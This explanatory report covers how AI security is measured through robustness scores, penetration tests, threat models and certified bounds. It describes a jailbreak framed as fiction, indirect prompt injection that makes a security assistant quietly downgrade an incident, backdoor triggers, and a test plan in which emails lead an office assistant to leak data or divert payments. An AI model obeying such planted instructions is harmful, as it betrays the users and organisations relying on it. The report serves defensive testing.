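# Adversarial Robustness Scores and Penetration Tests as Measures of AI System Security

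## What is being measured when an AI system is called secure

AI security testing is the practice of attacking an AI system under test conditions to learn how well it would withstand people who want to misuse it. Much of this testing uses one of two instruments. A robustness score is a single figure for how well a model or system withstands a defined set of attacks, such as the share of attempts that failed. A penetration test is an authorised, time-limited attempt by skilled testers to break a defined system, and it ends in a written report of what they did and how. Companies and officials cite both as evidence that a system is secure. How well either supports that claim depends on what the testers attacked and what they allowed the attacker to do. Both are also limited by a logical difficulty that all security testing shares.

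### Models, systems and adversaries

A model is the trained component that takes in an image or text and returns a label, a prediction or more text. An AI system is a model together with its prompts, filters, tools, data, permissions and the software around it. A bank's chat assistant, for example, is a system. The language model inside it may also run inside many other companies' products, with different standing instructions, filters and powers to look up accounts or send mail.

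The distinction between model and system matters because the harm an attack can do depends on what the model can reach. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, point out that the same text can be harmless in a sandboxed chatbot and dangerous in an agent with permission to write to a database. Secure parts can also interact in ways that leave the whole open to attack, as Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) observe in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, and a secure system can contain an insecure model if the right controls surround it. A good or bad result for the model therefore shows little about the system's security until someone has examined the other parts, since attackers target the weakest part, whether or not it is AI.

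Security also differs from reliability, which is how well something works in ordinary use. Reliable software has to cope with random errors and mistakes. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, calls this programming Murphy's computer, after the law that anything that can go wrong will. He contrasts it with writing secure software, which Anderson and his colleague Roger Needham had called programming Satan's computer, because an opponent chooses the error and when it happens.

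Average-case measurement records how often a system fails on inputs as they normally arrive, while worst-case measurement is about whether any input within an attacker's reach makes it fail. Security depends on the worst case. Suppose a chatbot's filter misses one in every 10,000 forbidden requests when ordinary users word them. That is a good average, but attackers search for wording that gets through. Anyone who finds it can reuse it or post it online, so for that person the filter may fail nearly every time.

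### Three attacks

The oldest of the standard examples is an attack on an image classifier, a model that assigns a label to a picture. An attacker takes a photograph of a cat that the classifier recognises and changes the pixels so slightly that a person sees no difference, but the classifier labels the new image a toaster. Researchers usually limit how much the attacker can change. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical limit of 8/255 per pixel, or eight steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. It is easy to tell whether the attack worked, because the label is either right or wrong.

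A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets a model to do something its developer has told it not to do. For example, a developer might tell a chatbot not to write phishing emails, which trick people into giving up their passwords. The chatbot refuses when a user asks for one directly, but writes it when the user asks for the same email as a passage in a crime novel.

Prompt injection works through content that the system reads. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) describes a hypothetical assistant that helps a company's security staff by summarising alerts, looking up threat reports and recommending how serious each incident is. An attacker plants instructions in a text that the assistant later retrieves. The assistant follows the instructions instead of treating them as evidence and downgrades a serious incident, and no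 human analyst hears of it. The attacker does not need to steal a password or break into a server. This is indirect prompt injection because the instructions came through a document, not from the user. The user is the victim of this attack, whereas the user carries out a jailbreak. The categories overlap because, as Hashemi Natanzi and Tang note, a jailbreak can be the goal of a prompt injection.

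Robustness is measured less precisely for language models than for image classifiers. For a classifier, surviving small pixel changes is an exact condition, though Rando and colleagues regard it as necessary rather than sufficient for robustness. With a language model, the attacker is usually allowed to type anything, and someone has to judge whether the reply was harmful. A 5% attack success rate against a chatbot therefore depends on many more decisions by the tester than the same rate against a classifier.

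### The two instruments

To produce a robustness score, a tester chooses a target, a set of attacks or a way to generate them, a limit on what the attacker may do, and a rule for what counts as success. Software then carries out most of the testing, often over thousands of attempts, and the result is a percentage. Repetition is needed because a language model can refuse a request once and grant it the next time. *AVISE* (2026), which presents a framework for evaluating AI security, repeats the criticism that most testing frameworks for language models treat each run as an isolated event when the results should be aggregated. OWASP's *AI security testing*, a guide from a software security non-profit, likewise asks testers to report rates instead of a single pass or fail.

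An adversarial robustness score combines worst-case and average-case measurement. For each test item, a person or program searches for an input that makes the system fail, and the score averages the outcomes. A low rate of successful attacks can therefore mean either that the system is strong or that the search was weak.

A penetration test starts from a written agreement on which system the testers may attack and within what limits. The work is skilled and largely improvised. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, penetration testers look for unexpected failures, chain small weaknesses together and try to reach a concrete goal such as stealing sensitive data. They then rank the vulnerabilities by severity, demonstrate realistic attack paths and recommend fixes. Their report might show that they reached the customer database through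 the support assistant, but it usually doesn't show what share of possible routes would have worked. A robustness score does give a rate, such as 4% of attacks succeeding, but not how serious the successful attacks were.

Classical penetration testing looks for results such as unauthorised access, exposed data or control of a machine, and by that standard the downgraded security alert might not count as a finding. Allahbakhsh and colleagues propose also counting behaviour that an attacker has induced and that defeats the purpose of the system. To avoid calling every wrong answer a penetration, they require a feasible path for an attacker, an explicit threat model (a statement of what is protected, from whom, and with what means the attacker works), an observable behaviour of the AI, and a violated objective. An error that no attacker induced, such as a chatbot getting a date wrong, is a reliability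 problem under this definition.

### Neighbouring kinds of test

Vulnerability scanning is the most mechanical of the methods related to penetration testing. The *Vulnerability Scanning* entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines it as a technique for identifying hosts (computers on a network), their attributes and their associated vulnerabilities. A scanner might report that a server runs an outdated program with a known vulnerability. A penetration tester tries to establish whether an intruder could exploit it.

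A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a fixed scoring method for comparing models. Most benchmarks contain ordinary tasks and give average-case results. When the tasks are attacks, the result is a robustness score. OWASP has separate headings for validating that a model performs as specified and for simulating attacks on it.

Red teaming is the broadest of these terms and the least settled. It began in military exercises, and in computer security it came to mean simulating an adversary. NIST's *red team exercise* entry describes a simulated attempt, under realistic conditions, to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes. This is broader than attacking a list of components and may include staff and procedures as well as machines. In AI, the term also covers searching for harmful behaviour when no intruder is involved. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) provisionally defines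 it as structured testing to find flaws and vulnerabilities in AI systems, and reports that the field has no consensus on its scope, structure or criteria.

The disagreement has practical effects. Sinha and colleagues compared 99 papers on AI red teaming with 69 on red teaming in conventional cybersecurity. All the AI papers described an attack on an AI component, but none reported scanning the system, analysing its vulnerabilities or exploiting the conventional software. None of the cybersecurity papers described an attack on an AI component. Published papers are an imperfect guide to what working teams do, but a buyer who hears that a product "passed red teaming" should ask whether the team tested the AI components, the conventional software or both.

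"Penetration testing" has a firmer meaning, though NIST's *penetration testing* entry collects seven definitions. In the one from the testing guide of NIST (2008), evaluators mimic real attacks and mostly look for combinations of vulnerabilities that yield more access than any single one would. Another describes testing that "verifies the extent to which" a system resists attempts to compromise it. This definition is much more ambitious because it requires measuring resistance, which a list of successful break-ins does not do. Usage in AI is looser. The OWASP guide first reserves "pentesting" for conventional security tests but later describes penetration tests that include the language model's reasoning as one layer of the target.

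In this report, "AI penetration testing" means testing an AI system by attacking it. The term can also mean using AI to attack other software, which is a separate subject.

### Why failed attacks prove so little

One working attack proves that someone can break a system, but a thousand failed attacks don't prove that the system is secure. In *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, Herley (2016) starts from the set of all systems that will avoid bad outcomes. We can observe that a system is outside this set when something bad happens. We can't observe that it is inside, because membership depends on an unlimited future, and a system with a clean record may still be attacked successfully later.

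No observation can refute the claim that an AI system is insecure unless it has a filter on its outputs, whether the claim is true or false. Refuting it would require a secure system without such a filter, and nobody can show that any system is secure. Herley's own example is having used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, which does not refute the advice that a longer password is necessary. New attacks can justify adding a defence, but no observation can show that a defence is unnecessary, so defences accumulate and their owners have no good way to rank them.

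Claiming only that a filter *improves* security does not by itself make the claim testable. If no difference shows up, a defender of the filter can always say that it has not been needed yet, just as passengers on ships with and without lifeboats have the same experience until a ship sinks. Herley proposes naming the conditions under which the measure should make an observable difference, and giving up the claim if it makes none. A robustness score can meet that requirement, since a tester can run the same attacks with the filter on and off and compare the results. But the comparison supports only a narrow conclusion. Herley remarks that one can check that a password withstands more guesses and call it more secure for that reason, but the conclusion is then true by definition and does not show whether the password's owner will suffer fewer break-ins. A model that resists more of the jailbreaks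 in a test set can likewise be called more secure by definition, but the test does not show whether the model will suffer fewer successful attacks in use.

Böhme (2024) argues in *Guarantees in Software Security* that a technique's failure to detect a flaw has "absolutely no bearing" on whether an exploitable flaw exists. This is right about the flaw itself, which is either there or not, but it seems too strong as advice on what to believe. Suppose a team thinks there is a 50% chance that a system has a serious flaw, and expects to find such a flaw 80% of the time if it exists. If the team finds nothing, the probability of a flaw should fall from 50% to about 17% (0.1 divided by 0.6). But the 80% figure is hard to establish, because nobody has the full list of flaws needed to work out what share a team misses, and the detection rate is close to zero for a kind of attack that no one has thought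 of yet. *Frontier AI Auditing* raises the same worry about simulated state-level attacks, which may fail where a real state would succeed.

### Security relative to assumptions

Cryptographers reply that they can show a scheme to be secure relative to stated assumptions. Herley and van Oorschot's *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* quotes the cryptographer Krawczyk, who agrees that no measurement can show attacks to be infeasible and concludes that only a formal mathematical model can. The usual proof is a reduction, which shows that anyone who could break the scheme could, with little further effort, solve a mathematical problem that experts believe to be hard. In Böhme's example, RSA encryption is secure on the assumption that nobody can factor large numbers efficiently, and an attacker with a suitable quantum computer would break that assumption.

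Herley does not object to proofs of this sort. They show that a scheme is sufficient under the assumptions, without claiming that it is necessary, and a successful attack would expose a mistake. Their weakness is that the assumptions may not match the real machine. Herley and van Oorschot describe an attack on a variant of SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, which already had a security proof. The proof's model left out the different ways real software reports errors, and the attackers used those differences to extract small amounts of the protected text. Böhme describes a similar case involving seL4, the core of an operating system. Researchers had proved that information in it flows only where the security policy permits, but Spectre, a weakness in the underlying processors discovered five years later, violated that property.

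AI systems can be proved secure only in limited cases. Where an attacker may make only small changes to an image's pixels, researchers can devise certified defences, which come with a proof that no change within the limit will alter the label. Rando and colleagues see little hope of comparable proofs for language models, because nobody has formally defined the harm to be prevented and the possible inputs are hard to bound. Testers can still make conditional claims, as cryptographers do, by stating which version of the system resisted which attacks, what access the attacker had, and how many tries were allowed.

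Some of these conditions are easier to correct than others. A leak of a system's hidden instructions would disprove a tester's assumption that attackers *cannot* see them. But on Herley's analysis, no observation could disprove an assumption that attackers *can* plant text in the company's documents, so the tester has to defend it as a judgement of what is plausible.

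## How a threat model is written and turned into tests

Security teams record judgements of this kind in a threat model before they start testing. Without one, a reader can't tell whether "3% of attacks succeeded" describes an amateur's afternoon of attempts or a month's work by a criminal group. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, treat a threat model as the rules of a game between an attacker and a defender. They want rules that restrict the attacker but still leave room to do damage, because nobody learns anything from a game that one side always wins.

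### The parts of a threat model

A threat model usually starts with a list of assets, meaning whatever the owner would mind losing. Conventional security sorts them under confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (data and outputs stay correct) and availability (the service keeps running). For language model systems, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang add five more objectives. One is agency control, which means the model cannot do more than its user intended or the organisation permits. An assistant that sends a harmless email nobody asked for violates agency control, even though no secret has leaked.

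The team then states what attackers want. An untargeted attacker on a classifier wants any wrong label, while a targeted attacker wants a particular one, such as "dog" for a picture of a cat. But real attackers care about consequences, which labels can fail to reflect. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which researchers made self-driving cars stop by showing them phantom human figures with no depth. The developers had given priority to human silhouettes, so the cars' software responded as they intended, and a tester who counted only wrong responses would have recorded no successful attack.

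Points of entry are the places where an attacker's material can get into the system. OWASP tells testers to list all of them, including retrieved documents, the outputs of tools and messages from other AI agents. Some are easy to overlook. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work on AI in industry, and 71.6% reported that outsiders had no access to their training data. Yet 10% of that group took more than three-quarters of their training data from public sources, where an outsider might alter it before the company collects it.

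Knowledge is what the attacker has learned about the system. A white-box attacker knows the model's internal parameters and often much else. The attacker can use the parameters to compute gradients, which show how a small change to each part of the input would raise or lower the model's error. The gradients can then guide the search for an input that makes the model fail. A black-box attacker cannot see the internals. If the system returns scores, such as a 93% probability that a web page is fraudulent, this attacker can alter the page, see the score fall to 90% and keep the change. If the system returns only a verdict, such as "blocked", the attacker learns little from a change until the verdict flips, so the search usually takes more tries. Some attackers don't even get a clear verdict. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, a spammer whom Facebook blocks typically cannot tell which of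 its four layers of defence was responsible.

Papers use these labels inconsistently. Apruzzese and colleagues found one paper whose white-box attacker knows the training data, a second whose white-box attacker does not, and a third that describes almost the same attacker as the second but uses the label "gray-box". They recommend writing instead that the attacker has "perfect", "limited" or "zero" knowledge of a named component, because someone who knows everything about the model may know nothing about the software that prepares its inputs.

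Access is what the attacker can do to each component, such as submit a query, read a file or change one. The wording here is often loose too. Apruzzese and colleagues quote a sentence in which the attacker has both "no access to the target model" and "API access to the target model". In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, only 4.1% of respondents reported giving outsiders the access that white-box evasion requires (evasion means getting a finished model to misjudge an input), while 34.6% reported giving them the access that black-box evasion requires. The survey dates from 2023 and left out people who worked only with tools like ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence about chatbots that anyone can query.

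Researchers often measure an attacker's resources in queries, which can mislead. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a 2021 contest in which entrants had to alter ten phishing pages to evade seven detectors. Four teams succeeded with every page. The winners used 320 queries and the fourth-placed team 9,982, but the winners were two specialists who finished on the 42nd and last day, while the fourth team had probably automated most of the work. The third-placed entrant, working alone, needed 608 queries and 12 days. The winners had waited to see how others did, so 42 days overstates their labour, but the query count leaves out their expertise.

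An attack can also end early because someone notices it. Facebook's outermost layer looks for automated activity, which stops an attacker who sends many queries in a short time. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a social media site might ban someone after the first attempt to upload a forbidden picture. A tester can represent this with a stopping rule that ends the attempt once an alert would have led someone to act. The survey by Grosse and colleagues gives some idea of realistic query limits. In it, 36.5% of respondents allowed outsiders no queries, about 16% allowed fewer than 100, and about 16% set no limit. Only 13% fell in between, although most of the black-box attacks that they compared with the survey needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. A tester who can run only two settings should probably choose a handful of tries and an unlimited number.

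### What the catalogues supply

People writing a threat model can start from the attacks catalogued in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which NIST publishes as AI 100-2. The catalogue separates predictive AI, such as classifiers, from generative AI, and sorts attacks by whether the attacker wants to violate availability, integrity, privacy or, for generative systems, the restrictions on misuse. For predictive systems it also lists six attacker capabilities, including control of the training data, control of the source code and the ability to send queries. An assessor can look up a backdoor attack, in which a hidden pattern triggers a chosen output, and see that it normally requires control of both the training data and the inputs to the finished model. Each attack has an identifier, so two teams can be sure they mean the same one.

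Vassilev and colleagues deliberately do not recommend an acceptable level of risk, because that depends on the application. They also leave conventional attacks on the surrounding platform to other catalogues. An assessor who used only this list would find no entry for a stolen administrator password.

MITRE ATLAS is a public knowledge base of attack techniques and incidents, run by the American non-profit MITRE. Vassilev and colleagues take one case from it, in which someone submitted many similar but not identical samples of a ransomware family through a virus-sharing platform, and VirusTotal began to misclassify that family. Such a case proves that an attack is feasible outside a laboratory, but it cannot be used to estimate how often attacks succeed, because nobody knows how many other attempts failed or went unnoticed.

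OWASP's guide is the closest of the three to a test plan. Testers collect known attacks, leave out those whose success the owner would accept, adapt the rest to the system and choose a way to detect whether each one succeeds. For a system that retrieves documents, they plant test material using access an attacker would realistically have, such as the ability to edit a wiki page or comment on a support ticket. They also place some of it where it is unlikely to rank first in a search, since retrieval software can bring up unexpected passages. The assessor still has to decide which harms the owner can tolerate and how likely an attacker is to get material in unnoticed. Public catalogues of attacks also don't identify which of a company's files are valuable or who might want them.

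### A worked example: an office assistant

Suppose a firm of 200 people installs an assistant built on a commercial language model. The assistant reads each employee's incoming mail, searches the company's files for them and can send mail from their account.

The assets include the customer list, the payroll file, contracts and any passwords staff have emailed each other. The firm also needs its payment details to stay correct, its outgoing email to contain only what employees meant to send, and the assistant to keep working on a busy day.

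Incoming mail is the widest point of entry, because anyone can write to the firm and the assistant reads attachments as well as messages. Company files can also carry an attack, since some came from suppliers and customers, and so can employees' own requests. Conventional attackers would also try the mail server, search index, login system and vendor's model updates that the assistant depends on.

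The firm could write many attacker profiles from these lists. The three below differ in the attacker's goals, knowledge and resources. The figures are illustrative.

| | Outside sender | Curious employee | Fraud group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Obtain the customer list | Read the payroll file | Divert a payment owed to a supplier |
| Entry point | Any incoming email | Requests to the assistant | Email from a supplier's account that the group has taken over |
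| Knowledge | The firm uses some assistant | What an ordinary user sees | The product's design and standing instructions |
| Feedback | None, unless data arrives | The full text of every answer | Full on a purchased copy, none from the firm's own assistant |
| Budget | 10 emails in a month | 50 requests in a week | Unlimited rehearsal, then 3 emails |
| Likely detection | An employee reports a strange email | A reviewer reads the logs | The accounts department telephones the supplier |

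The outside sender matches what Hashemi Natanzi and Tang call an external-content adversary, who controls material that the system will later read. To test this profile, the testers put a decoy customer list containing a unique marker among the company files. They send ten emails from outside through the real mail server, so that the firm's usual filters apply, while a test employee asks the assistant to summarise unread mail. An attempt succeeds if the decoy's contents reach an outside mailbox in a message the employee did not approve. The testers check the outgoing mail as well as the assistant's replies, because OWASP advises that downstream effects are easier to detect where they happen. They also look for reworded or encoded copies, which a search for the exact marker would miss.

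To test the threat from a curious employee, a tester logs in with an ordinary account that has no permission to open the payroll file and makes fifty requests. The attack succeeds if any passage from a decoy payroll file enters the material retrieved for that account, even if no salary appears in an answer. OWASP counts it as a failure when the search component hands over an unauthorised passage, even if the model declines to repeat it, because the data has already crossed the boundary that the permissions were supposed to enforce. The testers can check for this by querying the search index with the same credentials, without involving the language model.

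The fraud group gets a copy of the assistant, configured like the firm's, and unlimited time to practise on it. It then sends three emails from an address that the firm's systems recognise as a supplier's. The attack succeeds if the assistant sends the accounts department a message giving the testers' account number as the supplier's, and nobody intervenes before the next payment run. The testers stop at that point, so no money moves. If an alert goes off but staff would have read it a day too late, the attack still counts as a success.

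Before any of this, the testers should confirm that the controls work in ordinary conditions. If the assistant can't find the customer list even for an employee who is entitled to it, ten failed attacks provide no evidence about its defences. The firm should also record what it has not tested. None of the three profiles covers a corrupt administrator or a tampered update from the vendor, and OWASP treats such gaps as findings. The written scope should specify which tests may touch live mailboxes.

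### From a threat model to a probability

A threat model like the firm's defines what counts as a successful attack, but a percentage also requires a defined population. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) provides one through a "probabilistic threat model", which it defines for jailbreaks as a set of three components, M = (s, 𝒟, C).

The success criteria, s, take a harmful request and the system's response and return 1 if the response is truly undesirable and 0 if it is not. The goal distribution, 𝒟, describes which harmful requests attackers make and how often. The conditions, C, cover everything else that governs the attack, such as resources, information and constraints. In the simplest case, where each goal gets one try, the quantity of interest is the attack success probability:

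α = the probability that s = 1 when a goal is drawn at random from 𝒟 and attacked under C.

Nobody can observe α directly, so each component needs a practical substitute. A judge J, which may be a person, a rule or another model, stands in for s. A finite set of test requests D stands in for 𝒟, and a written protocol implements C. The attack success rate, which is the share of goals in D that J marks as achieved, is an estimate of α. Chouldechova and colleagues stress that conclusions should be about s, not J, since a judge often approximates the criteria poorly. Precise criteria are not enough either. If a tester defined an undesirable response as one that contains the word "hibiscus", a judge could apply that definition perfectly without measuring anything of interest.

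To apply the definition to the office assistant, we treat a goal as something the attacker wants done, and the response as the assistant's actions as well as its text. For the outside sender, s is "confidential data left the firm without approval", and J is the tester's check of outgoing mail. The protocol fixes the version of the assistant, the mail filters, the ten emails and the month. It also specifies whether testers may develop attacks on the firm's own assistant or only on a different model, in the hope that the attacks transfer. Finally, it specifies whether one success in ten tries counts as success for the whole goal, because two published rates can be impossible to compare if they treat this differently.

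The goal distribution is the least familiar component, and it can change the score a good deal. Imagine that attackers achieve payment fraud in 2% of tests, document theft in 10% and disruption of the service in 40%. If the firm thinks 60% of attackers want fraud, 30% want documents and 10% want disruption, the overall success probability is

0.6 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.082, or 8.2%.

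A test set with equal numbers of each goal would give 17.3% for the same assistant and the same attacks. Both figures are correct, but for different populations of attackers. The firm will usually be guessing at the weights, so it should also publish the three separate rates. An average also assumes that attackers have fixed goals. Someone who only wants to hurt the firm will try whatever works, so the 40% rate is the relevant one for that attacker.

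### The dispute over realism

Much of the research on robustness has used threat models that describe few real attackers. Gilmer and colleagues inferred a standard set of rules from well over fifty papers on defending classifiers. Under these rules, the attacker receives a randomly chosen input, such as the cat photograph, and may change it only slightly. Many of the papers justified this limit by saying that the change had to escape human notice. Gilmer and colleagues searched for a real product where an attacker would face that constraint and found no compelling example. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, and someone streaming a pirated boxing match can crop the picture heavily to get it past a copyright filter, because the viewers also want the stream to get through.

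Gilmer and colleagues also tested what happens when the rules change. At the time, the best defence for a standard set of images of handwritten digits had survived many attempts to break it with small changes, including attempts by experts who knew every parameter of the model. When the attacker could alter the background freely as long as the digit stayed legible, the defence's robustness fell to 0%. The researchers then drew a line across the image at a random angle. This attack used no knowledge of the model and took a median of six tries to cause an error.

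Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, dissented from part of the paper. His colleagues argued that a classifier should be easier to attack if it makes mistakes on a larger share of the inputs open to an attacker, so a defence that raises ordinary error makes the classifier less secure. Goodfellow replied that security depends on whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models, and that researchers should weigh ordinary accuracy against accuracy under attack according to how often they expect an attacker. In an example reproduced in the paper, one defended model made more mistakes on ordinary inputs than an undefended one, so it was preferable only if attackers of the specified kind were present at least 7.1% of the time. This is a sensible way to choose a spam filter, where errors add up, but it seems less suited to a system in which a single successful attack would be ruinous.

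Apruzzese and colleagues looked for evidence of what real attackers do. They searched the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports, and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". A security company then gave them a month of logs from its phishing detector. They reviewed about 4,600 of the 9,174 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain and picked out 100 that might have been adversarial examples. These pages used simple tricks, such as blurred or cropped logos and altered company names, and did not look like the product of gradient calculations. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same argument about software for detecting network intrusions. Outsiders cannot normally query such software, let alone read its gradients.

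This evidence is suggestive, but the sample included only pages the detector was uncertain about. It would have missed any attack that made the detector confidently accept a phishing page, which is what a good gradient-based attack would aim for. Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they cannot tell for certain how an attacker made a given page. When they presented the work in February 2023, their slide on whether real attackers compute gradients read "We cannot prove it (yet)". *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) assumes that an attacker without gradients would run much the same search, trying random changes and keeping the best. If so, gradients mainly save effort, and attackers without them may be able to exploit the same weaknesses with more work.

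The traditional reply to appeals to realism is Kerckhoffs's principle. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a nineteenth-century writer on military ciphers, held that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Designs leak, staff change jobs, and an attacker can often buy the same product. A defender who relies on attackers not knowing the design also has no way of knowing when they have learned it. OWASP applies a version of this principle to known attacks. It tells testers always to assume that attackers are aware of them, and it expects widely available tools to make simple variations easy to produce. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that researchers may study attackers with perfect knowledge, but they object to treating defences against weaker attackers as worthless, because weaker attackers are more likely and companies have limited money to spend.

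The principle doesn't fully apply to AI. A neural network usually has no equivalent of a cipher's key, a small secret that its owner can replace after a leak. Security proofs are also rare for AI, so most systems would fail if the principle were applied strictly.

The two sides are also arguing partly about different components of the threat model. Kerckhoffs's principle is about what the attacker knows, while Gilmer and colleagues mainly object to unrealistic limits on what the attacker may do. Full knowledge does not make up for such limits, as the handwritten digits example showed. A tester can satisfy both sides by giving the attacker complete knowledge of the defence and every action available to a real attacker. The remaining disagreement is about cost, and here the right threat model depends on the decision someone has to make.

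A researcher comparing two ways of training a classifier can reasonably use the small-change rules, because they make the comparison exact, but the result is little help in judging the risk of break-ins. The firm with the office assistant needs to know whether it can let the assistant send mail this month. The outside-sender test addresses that question directly, though its result may no longer hold if the product's instructions leak or attack tools get cheaper. The fraud-group test shows whether the protection survives an attacker who knows the design. If the assistant withstands the outside sender but fails against the group, the firm may be relying on attackers not knowing the design, and it may accept that risk for a while. The vendor is in a worse position, because it sells the same assistant to thousands of customers, any of whom could be using it to practice attacks.

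## How a robustness score for an image classifier is computed

Few real attackers follow the small-change rules, but the rules let researchers specify exactly what an attacker may do to an image, which gives the score a definite true value. Testers usually can't calculate that value, so they use attacks to find an upper bound or proofs to find a lower bound.

### Robust accuracy and the perturbation limit

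Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly whichever permitted change the attacker makes. As a formula:

RA(f, Δ) = (1/n) × Σᵢ 1[ f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ in Δ ]

Here f is the classifier, xᵢ is one of n test images, yᵢ is its correct label, and Δ is the set of permitted changes δ. The bracketed term is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. An image counts as a failure if even one permitted change produces a wrong label. Making no change is also permitted, so an image that the classifier already gets wrong counts as a failure, and robust accuracy can't exceed ordinary accuracy.

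Researchers usually define Δ by choosing a norm, which is a rule for turning a list of changes into one size, and a limit ε on that size. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, write this as Δ = {δ : ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε}, where p identifies the norm. Many of the tests use CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories such as cats and ships. Each picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values apiece, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. Researchers rescale these numbers to run from 0 to 1, so they write a limit of eight steps as 8/255.

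The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. Under a limit of 8/255, a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, and the attacker can change all 3,072 values at once. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, as with ordinary geometric distance. Its usual limit of 0.5 lets the attacker shift one value by half its range, or every value by a little over two steps. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the sizes of the changes. A limit of 12 lets the attacker turn four black pixels white, or move every value by about one step. None of these limits allows every change that another allows. For example, turning four black pixels white breaks the ℓ∞ limit, while moving every value by eight steps satisfies it but has an ℓ1 norm of about 96, well over the limit of 12.

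### Upper and lower bounds

Nobody can test every permitted change to an image. Even if we count only whole brightness steps, each colour value has up to 17 options under the 8/255 limit, so a single image has about 10^3,780 permitted versions. Testers therefore search for a version that the model mislabels, most often with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD computes the gradient of the model's error and moves each colour value slightly, perhaps by 2/255, in the direction that raises the error. It then moves any value that has passed the limit back within it, and repeats both steps perhaps 100 times. The attack succeeds if the label becomes wrong.

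If the search finds such a change, the image is certainly not robust. If it finds none, the tester counts the image as robust, although a better search might have broken it. These errors can only raise the score, so an attack-based score is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues give a worked example in *RobustBench*, a software library with a public leaderboard, using 50 images and a 2019 model that labels 46 of them correctly. A simple PGD attack left the model with 58% robust accuracy. A stronger version broke 19 of the 46 images and left the same model with 54%. Another run, with a different measure of the model's error, broke one of the remaining 27 and left 52%.

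The bound applies only to the images tested. This model scores higher on the full leaderboard test, at 59.53%, even though the attack is stronger, because a sample of fifty images has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. With 10,000 images, the standard error is about half a point.

The same example gives two attack success rates, depending on which images are counted. *Evaluating the Evaluators*, by Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, uses the share of all test images that end up mislabeled within the limit, which is 48% here. A tester who leaves out the four images that were mislabeled from the start would report 43%, or 20 out of 46.

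A certified score counts only images for which someone has a proof. One simple method starts with the range each colour value could take, such as 112 to 128, and works out the resulting range of every number inside the network, layer by layer. If the lowest possible score for "cat" is still above the highest possible score for every other label, no permitted change can alter the label. These ranges are usually wider than any real image could produce, so the method fails to prove some images that are in fact safe. A certified score is therefore a lower bound:

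certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

A model's provable robust accuracy, which is a lower bound, can be very close to its accuracy under attack. RobustBench lists a 2020 model with 32.24% provable robust accuracy and 32.64% accuracy under attack. On 10,000 images, that leaves about 40 that are neither proven robust nor successfully attacked. But the model labels only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. The top model on the same list scores 73.71% under attack and has no lower bound listed, so a better attack could still lower that figure substantially.

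Robustness is hard to prove for large networks. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, reserves exact bound calculations for networks with fewer than a million parameters. Randomised smoothing can be applied to larger networks. It classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common label. The resulting guarantee is for the ℓ2 norm, holds with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%, and covers the smoothed classifier, not the original. Any proof also depends on the correctness of the software that produced it, and Talluri cites a study that found bugs in three established verification tools.

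### Gradient masking

An attack-based score can be far higher than the classifier's true robustness if the defence interferes with the attack's gradients. Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classifying the image. Most tiny changes then have no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. The harmful changes still exist. Moving a value from 119 to 121 moves its rounded version from 112 to 128, so the defence turns a change of 2 into a change of 16. Researchers use the term gradient masking for defences that hide the gradients without removing the weakness.

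Gradient masking misled much of the early research. Talluri reports that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke seven defences from a single machine learning conference in 2018 after tracing their apparent robustness to unusable gradients. Two years later, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein re-tested more than fifty defended models with a stronger set of attacks and found lower robust accuracy than originally reported in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points. On RobustBench, one defended model from 2020 has 93.79% ordinary accuracy but only 0.26% under attack, and another from the same year falls from 91.03% to zero. Masking may not explain every failure on the list, since a weak attack can also inflate a score.

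A tester who suspects masking can avoid relying on the defence's own gradients. With the rounding defence, the tester could calculate gradients as if the rounding were not there. A similar substitution reduced the score of MeanSparse, a defence that suppresses small variations in a network's internal features, from 75.28% to 73.10%. The tester can also craft the altered images on a related model and try them on the defended one. This helped reduce the score of a defence called Stable Neural ODE from 71.28% to 64.20%. The tester can also use a search that needs no gradients. Testers reduced the apparent score of one defence from 2020 from 18.50% to 7.40%, mainly by restarting such a search thirty times.

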